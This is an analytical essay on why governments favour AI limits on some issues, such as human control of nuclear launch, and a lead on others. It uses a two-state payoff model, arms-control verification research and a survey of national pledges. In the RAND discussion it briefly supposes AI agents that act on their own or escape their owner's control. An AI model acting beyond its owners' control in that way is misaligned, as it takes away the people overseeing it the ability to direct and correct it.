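# How government preferences for AI restraint differ from issue to issue

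## What restraint on AI means and which issues are in play

In international politics, restraint on artificial intelligence (AI) means that a state does not build or use something that it could. Governments' preferences for restraint depend on the particular use of AI, so there is no single answer to whether a government "wants AI restraint". A government can, without contradiction, want every state to keep machines out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, want only loose rules for armed drones, and want its own companies to stay ahead in the most capable AI models.

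Two outcomes matter most in what follows: mutual restraint, in which a state and its rival both hold back, and a unilateral lead, in which one state goes ahead while its rival refrains or falls behind. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses "restraint" more narrowly, to mean a decision by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if it comes to own AI that would make this easy. The paper sets aside proposals to refrain from developing such AI at all. The wider sense better suits a comparison of issues, because some of the limits under discussion apply to using AI and others to building it.

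A limit on AI in the control of nuclear launch might bar machines from ordering a launch. Software could still sort radar data or draft options, but a human would have to give the order. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A limit on these weapons might ban one class outright, such as those that target people rather than vehicles or missiles, and regulate how the rest are used.

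AI models could also help someone make a biological weapon by explaining how to grow or alter a dangerous pathogen. A limit would require developers to make their models refuse such requests. The last issue is frontier capability, meaning the abilities of the most advanced general-purpose models at a given time. A limit could cap the computing power used to train a model, or the supply of advanced chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several propose controlling chips much as nuclear agreements control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that a bomb needs.

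States give up much more under some forms of AI restraint than under others. A state that keeps a human in charge of nuclear launch gives up one use of AI but keeps the technology. The same is true of a state whose companies train their models to refuse questions about pathogens, since those models can still write code and design products. A ban on some autonomous weapons is a larger sacrifice for an army that expects to fight with cheap drones, though the country's civilian laboratories may lose little. A cap on training or chips limits the general ability of AI models, so the state also loses the civilian and military benefits that more capable models would have brought.

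### Preferences, positions and actions

Governments publish their positions, but their preferences have to be inferred, and the two can differ widely. In *Taking Preferences Seriously*, Moravcsik (1997) defines state preferences as an ordering of the substantive outcomes that international politics might produce. He distinguishes them from strategies, tactics and policies, in which he includes negotiating demands and temporary bargaining positions. A preference in his sense exists before bargaining begins and is independent of what other states do, while a position usually depends on it. A delegation may ask for more than it wants to have something to trade away, or oppose a draft it likes because it expects a rival to cheat.

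If two states, A and B, are considering a ban on one kind of autonomous weapon, there are four possible outcomes: both hold back, both build, only A builds, or only B builds. A's preference ordering is its ranking of these outcomes from best to worst. Game theorists have names for the main patterns of preferences, including the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock. If A builds the weapon, it may have ranked "only A builds" first, or it may have ranked "both hold back" first and built only because it expected B to build. An observer would see the same action in either case, so actions are imperfect evidence of preferences too.

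In Moravcsik's theory, a state represents some part of its society, never all of it equally, and coalitions compete to capture it. Executives, regulators and ruling parties sometimes run partly independent foreign policies. A country's position on autonomous weapons may therefore come from officials who have little say over its chip exports, and a change of government can reorder the country's preferences.

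Governments also have reasons to mislead. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that states have private information about their capabilities and resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it. He was explaining why states fight when both would gain from a settlement, but his reasoning also applies to arms control. A state that is behind can call for a ban to slow the leader down, and a state that is secretly ahead can call for a freeze to keep its lead.

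Diplomatic talk can have value. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) models crisis bargaining in which a threatened state can do more than choose whether to back down. A state that senses hostility may, for example, build arms or realign its alliances. In this model, even "cheap talk", meaning statements that require no sacrifice from the speaker, can change what an adversary believes about intentions.

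A government's statement is better evidence of its preferences when going back on it would do the government more harm. A brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "costly signals" for statements and actions that would harm the sender politically, financially or in reputation if it failed to make good on them. The brief includes public policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies, because an audience at home or abroad may hold the government to its word. Other signals require spending at the start, such as large testing facilities for AI, or continued spending, such as ongoing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres.

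Even a sincere promise may not last, and Patell and Guest give two reasons. A penalty that deters a government today may look trivial once AI has made that government far stronger, which they call the power shift problem. Intentions also change, because officials leave office and those who stay may want different things once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest also doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary. Since the difficulty grows with how much a government could gain by breaking its promise, a pledge about frontier capability should reassure a rival less than an equally sincere pledge about who may order a nuclear launch.

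### Declarations, treaties and the rule of consensus

A political declaration is a statement of intent by governments that creates no legal duties. A binding instrument is a treaty, or a protocol to a treaty, that creates legal duties only for the states that join it.

Proposals on autonomous weapons show the difference in practice. Anand and Puscas (2023), in *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, compared the texts that states had submitted by 2022. Eight states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, offered a draft protocol with prohibitions, a yearly conference and yearly reports on compliance. The United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea offered principles and good practices that each state could apply within its own national system. A state that joined the protocol and then ignored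 it would break the law. A state that ignored the good practices would at most embarrass itself, unless it also broke the existing rules of humanitarian law that the six governments restated. (Humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm proportionate.)

These states submitted their texts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty banning or restricting weapons that cause needless suffering to soldiers or strike civilians indiscriminately. The convention itself contains only general provisions, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The prohibitions are in five protocols, and any party may propose another. Protocol IV forbids the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently. States agreed on it in 1995, before anyone had used such a weapon.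 States join each protocol separately, and in July 2023 the convention had 126 parties and Protocol IV had 109.

Since 2017 the parties have discussed autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group adopted eleven guiding principles in 2018 and 2019, but then disagreed about what legal form further measures should take. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, delegations in 2021 variously proposed a binding instrument, a political declaration, a clarification of existing law, or no further legal measures, and the group could not even agree on how to report its deliberations.

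In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to formulate, by consensus, elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. In the United Nations' transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026), the group's chair tells a preparatory meeting that the work took thirty days of formal sessions over three years and ended with a consensus report on 4 September 2026. The group cannot make law and reports to the parties, who agreed in November 2026 to spend two years elaborating an instrument, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

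The parties decide by consensus. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026), a paper by two UN disarmament officials, defines consensus as the absence of a formal objection from any state. Unlike unanimity, it does not require every state to agree. A state can let a text pass while recording its reservations or "dissociating" itself from the parts it dislikes. In July 2025 the United States let the final report of a UN working group on information security pass but dissociated itself from four paragraphs over references to gender and the UN's development goals. At the September 2026 meeting, Russia welcomed the expert group's report but said it saw no convincing arguments for new restrictions or prohibitions on autonomous weapons. So joining a consensus is weak evidence that a government wants what the text describes.

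The consensus rule also gives every party the power to stop a decision. Ebo and Prizeman report growing complaints that one or a few states use consensus as a de facto veto, and Mexico said in 2024 that consensus could no longer count as an imperative. The UN General Assembly can avoid this problem because its members can vote. In a recent session, its disarmament committee put 49 of the 63 proposals it adopted to a vote. But the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that the Assembly's resolutions are recommendations with no legal force. A majority can also mandate negotiations under the Assembly's voting rules, and Ebo and Prizeman see a trend in that direction. A treaty made that way would still bind only the states that chose to join, and those with the most advanced weapons could stay out. A government that insists the CCW is the proper forum may value the military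 and legal expertise there or may want to keep its veto, and its statement alone doesn't show which.

### Why AI as a whole is not one arms race

Most scholars who have examined the phrase "AI arms race" reject it for AI as a whole, though politicians and journalists often use it to describe competition between the United States and China. If the phrase were accurate, governments' preferences on individual issues would hardly matter, because every limit would help or hurt a side in a single contest.

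Their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, likens it to electricity and the internal combustion engine, which changed every industry and also made new weapons possible. He expects civilian uses to bring countries the larger advantages in the long run, because productivity gains compound. The Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) takes the same view. It suggests that one source of the confusion is that a few American and Chinese companies are in a nearly zero-sum fight for market share, and observers project that fight onto their countries.

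Scharre also applied a formal test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 defined an arms race by abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals at once. The threshold was real growth above 10 per cent a year, compared with a historical norm of 4 to 5 per cent. Scharre cited an estimate that the US Department of Defense spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of its budget. That figure is now dated, and the test could give a different result in another year, but the argument from AI's general-purpose nature does not depend on spending levels.

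The argument allows for arms races in particular weapons. Hatz found broad agreement among scholars that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, but also that it could include one in military applications. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) describes how one could start. Armies develop AI-enabled weapons under the pressure of smaller wars, the weapons spread, and the great powers notice. If their leaders come to believe that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons decide wars, each will feel pressure to out-produce the other. The term "arms race" could then fit competition in drones even if it poorly describes competition in models that write software.

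For military AI in general, Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe. In his example, if one side automates its battle decisions to react faster, the other must automate to keep up, and both may end up with less control over a war and no advantage. A government in this position could have good reason to want a limit that binds both sides, even while it builds military AI.

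Calling AI competition a race can itself influence policy. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) traces how the label has been used to argue against regulation in the United States and China. It quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who argued that America would beat China through innovation, not by putting European-style rules on its developers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China is not racing now, it may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold.

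Rivals may also refuse to separate one use of AI from another. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military analysts saw AlphaGo, the Go-playing program built by the company now called Google DeepMind. The analysts repeatedly connected the company's abilities with American state power. A government that thinks this way has reason to worry about a rival's general-purpose models even when the rival has sincerely accepted limits on its weapons.

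## How a government can want limits on one use and a lead on another

Whether a government wants a limit on a use of AI depends on what it would gain and what it would risk by going ahead. A small model with two states and hypothetical numbers illustrates how much this can explain.

### A model with two states

On each issue, a state either refrains or proceeds. Four quantities determine how well it does:

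- n is the state's own risk from proceeding, minus the benefit it keeps even if the rival proceeds too.
- b is the gain from proceeding alone.
- ℓ is the loss from refraining alone, which the model assumes to be larger than b.
- t is the harm that spills over to the state from the rival's system.

A computer with the authority to launch nuclear missiles could start a war over a false alarm, and it would give its owner little that a human officer could not, so n is high. A model that writes software and speeds up research benefits the country that has it even if the rival has one just as good, so n is low and may be negative.

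If both states refrain, each gets 0. A state that proceeds alone gets b − n. A state that refrains alone gets −ℓ − t, because it falls behind and suffers the spillover. If both proceed, each gets −n − t.

If a state expects its rival to refrain, it does better by proceeding whenever n is below b; if it expects the rival to proceed, the threshold is ℓ. It prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition whenever n is above −t. As n falls, the states face four different games in turn, shown here for b = 3, ℓ = 5 and t = 2.

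| n | Both refrain | Proceed alone | Refrain alone | Both proceed | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (above ℓ) | 0 | −3 | −7 | −8 | Restraint is best whatever the rival does |
| 4 (between b and ℓ) | 0 | −1 | −7 | −6 | Assurance game |
| 1 (between −t and b) | 0 | 2 | −7 | −3 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| −4 (below −t) | 0 | 7 | −7 | 2 | Deadlock |

When n is 6, a state refrains even if its rival goes ahead, because a payoff of −7 is better than −8. It doesn't need a treaty to hold it back, but it still has a reason to want one, since the rival's restraint would raise its payoff from −7 to 0. A government can therefore campaign hard for a limit on something it would not do anyway.

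At n = 4 the issue is an assurance game. Mutual restraint is the state's first choice. The state will refrain if it expects its rival to refrain (a payoff of 0 rather than −1) and proceed if it expects its rival to proceed (−6 rather than −7). Two states that both want restraint can therefore fail to achieve it just because they suspect each other.

At n = 1 the state faces a prisoner's dilemma. It does better by proceeding whether the rival refrains (2 rather than 0) or proceeds (−3 rather than −7). Both therefore proceed and get −3, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both refrained. At n = −4 the two states are in a deadlock. Each gets 2 when both proceed, and a limit on that issue alone would leave both worse off. A government in a deadlock may still urge its rival to stop, because a unilateral lead would be worth 7.

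The two states are equally hostile in all four cases, and only n changes. In reality, b, ℓ and t also differ between issues. For example, sole possession of the best general-purpose model is presumably worth more than sole possession of an automated launch system. Holding b, ℓ and t fixed shows that changing n alone is enough to produce the whole range.

The spillover t doesn't affect what a state does in a single round, because the state's own choice doesn't change the harm it suffers from its rival. The spillover affects only whether mutual restraint is better than mutual competition. If t rises from 2 to 5 in the deadlock case, both states get −1 when both proceed, and the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So a government that starts to fear a rival's accidents has more reason to bargain, but not to hold back on its own.

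Two states may also have different values of n on the same issue. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, points out that coordination cannot benefit both states if either prefers mutual competition to mutual restraint. Suppose one state has n = 1 and the other n = −4. Compared with mutual competition, mutual restraint would leave the first state 3 points better off and the second 2 points worse off. A limit could then work only as part of a larger deal, in which the first state offers the second something worth between 2 and 3 points on another issue. Oye calls this issue linkage, and it can turn a deadlock into a bargain if both governments can agree on what each concession is worth.

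### What makes cooperation easier or harder

The model has the same four outcomes that Jervis (1978) used in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* to analyze when rival states cooperate. He reasoned that cooperation becomes more likely when states gain more from mutual restraint, lose more from mutual competition, gain less by exploiting a rival, or lose less when a rival exploits them. Cooperation also depends on what each side expects the other to do.

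Jervis thought that the fear of exploitation drove the security dilemma most strongly. In the model, ℓ represents this fear. In the assurance game, if a state thinks that its rival will refrain with probability p, refraining is the better choice when p is at least (ℓ − n)/(ℓ − b). With n = 4 and the other values above, this threshold is 0.5. If ℓ rises to 13, the state must be at least 90 per cent sure that its rival will refrain before refraining is the better choice, even though mutual restraint is still its first preference.

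When American officials debated the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about how dangerous it would be to fall behind the Soviet Union. Opponents of a crash programme, Jervis writes, believed that the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought that a Soviet lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. They could have agreed entirely about Soviet intentions and still recommended different policies.

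Governments sometimes fail to consider mutual restraint. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, and if both did, and it favoured building. It left out the case in which neither built, which, as Jervis notes, strongly biased the analysis.

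Oye warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a shared interest must exist. He advises analysts who observe conflict to consider deadlock before asking why the parties failed to cooperate. His warning applies to much writing on AI, because calling the competition a prisoner's dilemma assumes that both governments would prefer mutual restraint.

Researchers have found that incentives differ even within the most advanced AI. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (Chase and Marcellino, 2025), published by the American research institute RAND, compares U.S. and Chinese incentives across five security problems that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might create. AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. According to a summary on the reference site Longterm Wiki, the five problems are "wonder weapons", shifts in power between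 states, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that act on their own, and instability.

Chase and Marcellino expect AGI to raise tensions, since it could change the balance of power or yield weapons that overwhelm a rival's intelligence and cyber defences. But they also see a common interest in preventing other dangers. Neither country could alone manage the risk that rogue actors develop new weapons of mass destruction or that autonomous agents set off a crisis, and both want to avoid a war that starts by miscalculation. In the model, a wonder weapon has a high b and a high ℓ. An AI agent that its owner cannot control has a high n, and also a high t if its actions cross borders.

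The paper concludes that at least some cooperation would probably help both countries avoid bad outcomes. Cooperation would take "a deliberate and carefully calibrated diplomatic effort", a phrase RAND quoted in its newsletter. The conclusion is two analysts' judgement of what would serve each country, and either government may see its interests differently.

Other researchers have modelled the race to AGI as one contest, and they disagree about the payoffs. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding wonder weapons and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse. Another RAND model compares the perceived benefit of being first with the perceived risks, and its results suggest that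 incentives will keep favouring acceleration.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion with a similar tool. It raises one value in its payoff matrix from 3 to 5, because cooperation would limit the dangers of advanced AI and might make military escalation less likely, and finds that the incentives favour cooperation overall. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would defeat its own purpose. Rivals might attack the project, or steal its results and keep pace. Successful theft would make b small, because the state that went ahead would not be alone for long. These works differ mainly in the values they assign, so the method cannot show which game Washington and Beijing are playing.

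They could even be playing "chicken", a game that the model leaves out. In chicken, mutual competition is the worst outcome for both sides, so a state that expects its rival to proceed will give way. The model excludes this game because ℓ is larger than b and a state's own risk is the same whether or not its rival proceeds. But a race might make both sides careless. If that added 5 to each state's risk in the n = 1 case, a state would get −8 when both proceed and −7 when it refrains alone. Each government would then want to convince the other that it will never stop, as Jervis explains. A vow to win the AI race no matter what might be a bargaining move of this kind.

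Governments can also try to change the payoffs. Oye mentions that American negotiators in the first strategic arms talks of the Cold War (SALT I) tried to teach their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Governments could use evidence about AI accidents in a similar way. If one government showed another that a system was less reliable than it seemed, the other would raise its estimate of n, which might move the issue from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game.

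### The chance of catching a cheat

In a single round with n = 1, both states proceed. If they face the same choice repeatedly, each can offer to refrain as long as the other does, and threaten to proceed permanently if it catches the other cheating. Whether the threat works depends on q, the chance of catching a cheat in each period, and δ, the weight a state gives to the next period. With δ = 0.9, a point in the next period is worth 0.9 points now.

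A state that cheats gains 2 in the current period. With probability q its rival catches it, and from the next period on both proceed and get −3. The present value of losing 3 points in every future period is 3δ/(1 − δ). Cheating does not pay if

2 ≤ 3qδ/(1 − δ), which is the same as δ ≥ 2/(2 + 3q).

If states always detect cheating, restraint can last as long as they give the next period at least 0.4 times the weight of the current one. The minimum weight rises to 0.57 if they have an even chance of detecting cheating, and to 0.87 if they have a 10 per cent chance. If nobody can detect cheating, no weight below 1 is enough.

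The weight a government gives to the next year reflects more than its patience. Oye observes that governments may also discount the future because they expect the structure of the game to change, and that political leaders in their final term probably discount it more than those who hope for re-election. If a government sees a 20 per cent chance each year that one side will win the AI contest for good, its weight on the next year cannot exceed 0.8. A bargain that needs a weight of 0.87 would then fail, however patient the government was.

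The threshold also depends on n, and its general form is (b − n)/[(b − n) + q(n + t)]. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, restraint needs a weight of 0.71 if n is 2, but 0.94 if n is 0 and 0.98 if n is −1. As the benefits of proceeding grow, cheating becomes more tempting, and the return to competition becomes a milder punishment. The same inspectors could therefore sustain a limit on one use of AI but not on another.

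Outside the prisoner's dilemma, detection serves a different purpose or none. A state with n = 6 would refrain even if it could not see what its rival was doing. In an assurance game, inspection serves to reassure, and Jervis thought it could ease the security dilemma when each side was ready to cooperate if the other would. In a deadlock, there is no limit to verify.

For AI, q may be low. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, contrast AI with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25. The two missiles looked identical from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that trained experts on both sides can check. Fujimoto and Benz know of no equivalent that would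 reveal in advance the harm an AI system might do. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts people can understand, but these methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept.

### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why states so seldom limit their arms, because a state that wants to prove its compliance could let inspectors in. The paper's explanation is that inspectors also learn other things. A visit to check that a base holds no banned weapons may also show how to attack the base.

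In their formal model, one state can arm and the other can monitor it. The arming state can open itself to inspection or stay closed, leaving its rival to rely on spies and satellites. A deal has to be transparent enough to deter cheating. It also has to be secure, so that the inspecting state does not learn so much that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If deterring cheating takes more openness than the inspected state can safely allow, no deal is possible.

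Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspection revealed nothing except whether a state was complying, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. With perfect monitoring, the worried state would learn of any arming at once and could respond as it would have without a deal. Both states would save the cost of arming in the meantime.

A small addition to the model above gives a rough version of the trade-off. Suppose that inspections leak secrets worth s points to the inspected state in each period while the agreement lasts. The required weight on the future becomes 2/(2 + q(3 − s)). Without inspectors, and with a 10 per cent chance of detection, it was 0.87. Moderate inspections that raise q to 0.5 and cost 1 point lower it to 0.67. Very intrusive ones that raise q to 0.9 but cost 2.8 points push it back up to 0.92, because the agreement is now hardly better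 than competition. (Coe and Vaynman's own mechanism is different, since in their model the danger is that the inspecting state exploits what it learns.)

Their historical cases show both sides of the problem. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, yet it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections that did take place never reassured the world, and this contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The great powers had most success limiting capital ships, the largest warships, because they could verify those limits by espionage.

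Most of the Cold War agreements that Coe and Vaynman discuss likewise covered weapons that each superpower could monitor by itself. Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. That makes the trade-off important, though we cannot tell from three settings how often it decided the outcome elsewhere.

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) tested a related argument on 24 technologies that modern states have used to arm themselves. They classified each technology by how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and by how deeply it is integrated into the armed forces and the civilian economy. When the two kinds of use look alike, a state needs closer monitoring to catch a violation. Inspectors checking a deeply integrated technology will also see many things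 they weren't looking for. In the model, the ease of telling uses apart affects q, and integration affects s.

Long-range ballistic missiles are easy to recognise and have few uses, and states have managed to limit them. Nuclear technology is harder to sort into peaceful and military activity, but it is not widely used, so states could accept intensive inspections. Warships and aircraft are widely used but easy to recognise, and agreements on them relied on national intelligence or on inspectors with limited access. Agreement is hardest when a technology is both hard to recognise and widely used. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone" and place drones, cyber weapons and space capabilities there. States failed to reach agreements on almost every technology in it. The comparison holds other influences equal, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the result.

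The four AI issues would face these obstacles to different degrees. The workings of a nuclear command system are among the most sensitive secrets a government holds, so no power is likely to let a rival's inspectors examine one, but the limit can hold without inspections if n is high enough. An autonomous drone can differ from a remotely piloted one only in software, which makes autonomous weapons even harder to sort than the drones in Vaynman and Volpe's data. With biological weapons, a foreign government can check whether a public AI model refuses test questions, but it cannot do this with a model that a laboratory keeps to itself. The most capable general models have most of the features of the dead zone. The same training run can serve a hospital or an army, and an inspector who looked closely enough to know which might learn how to build the model.

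### Limits of the model

The model gives each government one value of n, although agencies and parties within a government may want different things. Even a government that knows what it wants may be unable to carry out a strategy of reciprocity. Oye notes that arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint. Patell and Guest point out that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to develop powerful AI. A company's n may be lower than the government's because it leaves out much of the harm that would fall on the public.

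Vaynman (2026) argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control between adversaries possible, so internal division does not always work against restraint. The model cannot represent this effect because its payoffs never change.

The assumption that payoffs stay fixed is also the weakest one behind the detection threshold. Oye calls this quite a restrictive condition for repeated games and gives the example of a surprise attack, which changes the options available afterwards. Advanced AI may change them too. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, divides the path to AGI into four phases, from both countries pursuing it to both having it, and expects the choices and risks to differ in each. Cheating could itself cause the power shift that Patell and Guest describe. The cheating country would then never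 receive the −3 meant to deter it, so no value of q would be high enough to prevent cheating.

Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, went further, arguing that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt (another name for the assurance game) are usually inadequate models of cooperation between states. He called for better models of how states enforce agreements without a higher authority. The model here also has only two states, and Oye expected cooperation to become harder as the number of states grows. This matters particularly for autonomous weapons, because so many countries can build them.

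The most serious weakness is that nobody observes n, b, ℓ or t, and any choice a government makes fits some set of values. Some actions narrow the range. A government that binds itself before its rival does, and stays bound when the rival goes ahead, acts as if n were above ℓ. One that offers to stop if its rival stops, and accepts inspectors, probably prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition. Refusal is harder to interpret, because a government that rejects both a limit and the inspections that would enforce it may be in a deadlock, or it may want the limit but fear what the inspectors would find out, as Iraq did when it had no banned weapons left to hide.

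## Human control over nuclear launch

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said, in one form or another, that people will keep control over nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, collects their statements and lists none from Israel or North Korea. None of the statements is a treaty, and the association knew of no talks among the major nuclear powers about putting the principle into practice.

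The two-state model implies that governments should accept limits on AI more easily for nuclear launch than for the other three issues, and they do accept the principle. But when the UN General Assembly voted in 2025 to demand human control over entire nuclear command systems, no nuclear power voted in favour.

### The pledges

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an American advisory body, recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he says that he suggested in mid-2021 that the United States adopt such a policy. Pentagon staff found the idea odd and asked why anyone would let a machine decide. He thinks it got into the 2022 review of nuclear policy almost because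 the Pentagon staff had bigger things to worry about.

Britain published a version of this commitment in June 2022, promising to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. The main statements since then are as follows.

| Date | Document | Key wording |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | US, British and French paper for the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons |
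| October 2022 | US Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for all such actions, when a president decides "to initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment" |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
| Fiscal year 2025 | US National Defense Authorization Act | AI "should not compromise" the rule that carrying out a president's nuclear decisions takes "positive human actions" |
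| November 2025 | Chinese white paper on arms control | humans must "take the ultimate responsibility", with "all relevant weapons systems" under human control |
| February 2026 | India's foreign secretary | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control" |
| May 2026 | US report to the treaty's 2026 review conference | "retain – in all cases – a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing" a president's nuclear decisions |
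| 2026 | Russian report to the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" (unofficial translation) |

In a submission to the UN on military AI, Pakistan called human control over nuclear use "a principle Pakistan supports and urges all nuclear-weapon states to endorse", which is closer to an endorsement than a promise. Pakistan, the United States, Britain and France also endorsed the outcome document of a 2024 summit on military AI in South Korea, which repeats the wording the three Western powers used in 2022.

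The texts differ most in how much of the launch process they cover. Before a leader can decide to use nuclear weapons, someone has to detect an attack and prepare the options, and afterwards someone has to transmit the order and carry it out. The 2022 formula covers all of these steps because it applies to "informing and executing" the decision. The Biden–Xi text covers only the decision, so it would allow a machine to detect the attack, rank the responses and pass on the order, as long as a person made the choice.

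Pranay Vaddi, then the senior arms control official on the US National Security Council, told ChinaTalk that the United States worked for a couple of years to get a matching statement from China. He wouldn't call the result an agreement, but he counts it as a win when the same sentence appears in both governments' accounts of a meeting. McGuire adds that China is rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy.

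Even the wider American formula allows AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and equipment through which leaders learn of an attack and direct their nuclear forces. It requires a human for "critical" actions and lets each government decide which those are. McGuire says that reading the formula as "no AI in NC3" is profoundly wrong, and he expects AI to greatly benefit early warning and detection.

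The American law concerns the execution of a president's decision. Vaddi thinks its phrase "positive human actions" goes further than the earlier statements, because it suggests that a regional commander with delegated authority would also have to act in person. In the same law, Congress encouraged using machine learning to combine data from sensors and intelligence.

China's white paper is broad and does not address nuclear launch specifically. Its wording is also loose, since a commander can bear "ultimate responsibility" for a weapon that fires by itself. Russia described its current practice but made no promise about the future. A "decisive role" for people also leaves room for automation elsewhere in the system. The American wording has stayed in place after a change of president, although the United States removed a similar clause from its 2023 declaration on military AI.

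### What a person in the loop may still leave to the machine

*Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) identifies three areas of nuclear command in which states use or might use AI. The first is strategic warning, where software sifts satellite and radar data for signs of an attack. The second is targeting, including tracking moving targets. The third is decision support, where software analyses the situation and recommends actions. No government has published a limit on any of these uses beyond a general promise of human involvement.

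In each area, a machine's error can reach the person making the decision. A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one. In 1983 a malfunction caused the Soviet Union's partly automated Oko system to report incoming American missiles, but the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false. AI may make such mistakes harder to recognise because its users often cannot see how it reached a conclusion. Su and colleagues also note that there have been very few nuclear crises for a system to learn from, and that an enemy might corrupt its training data.

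A formal definition of human control does little to solve this. Since 2012 the Pentagon has counted a person as "in the loop" if a weapon needs a human operator to select and authorise specific targets. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but the weapon does not need that person's approval to attack. These definitions specify who must act, but not how long that person has to think or whether they have any information that did not pass through the same software.

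*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* (Ford 2026) describes how approval can become automatic. Christopher Ford, who ran the State Department's arms control and international security portfolio in 2020, writes that people under pressure may rely so heavily on a machine's recommendations that they in effect hand over their judgement. He cites press reports that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, a program that proposed people as targets. He also cites a report that an operator using Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, which cuts the time for each target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Ford says he cannot judge these reports from outside, and that the operators may have become much better at their work.

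Neither program controls nuclear weapons, but a president facing an attack warning would be under even greater time pressure. Suppose software reported an attack with high confidence and offered three responses, and the president chose the first within minutes. A human would have made the decision, as every pledge requires, but the software would have determined most of what he knew and every option he considered. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, warns about such software-generated options and about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. Kimball considers the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient.

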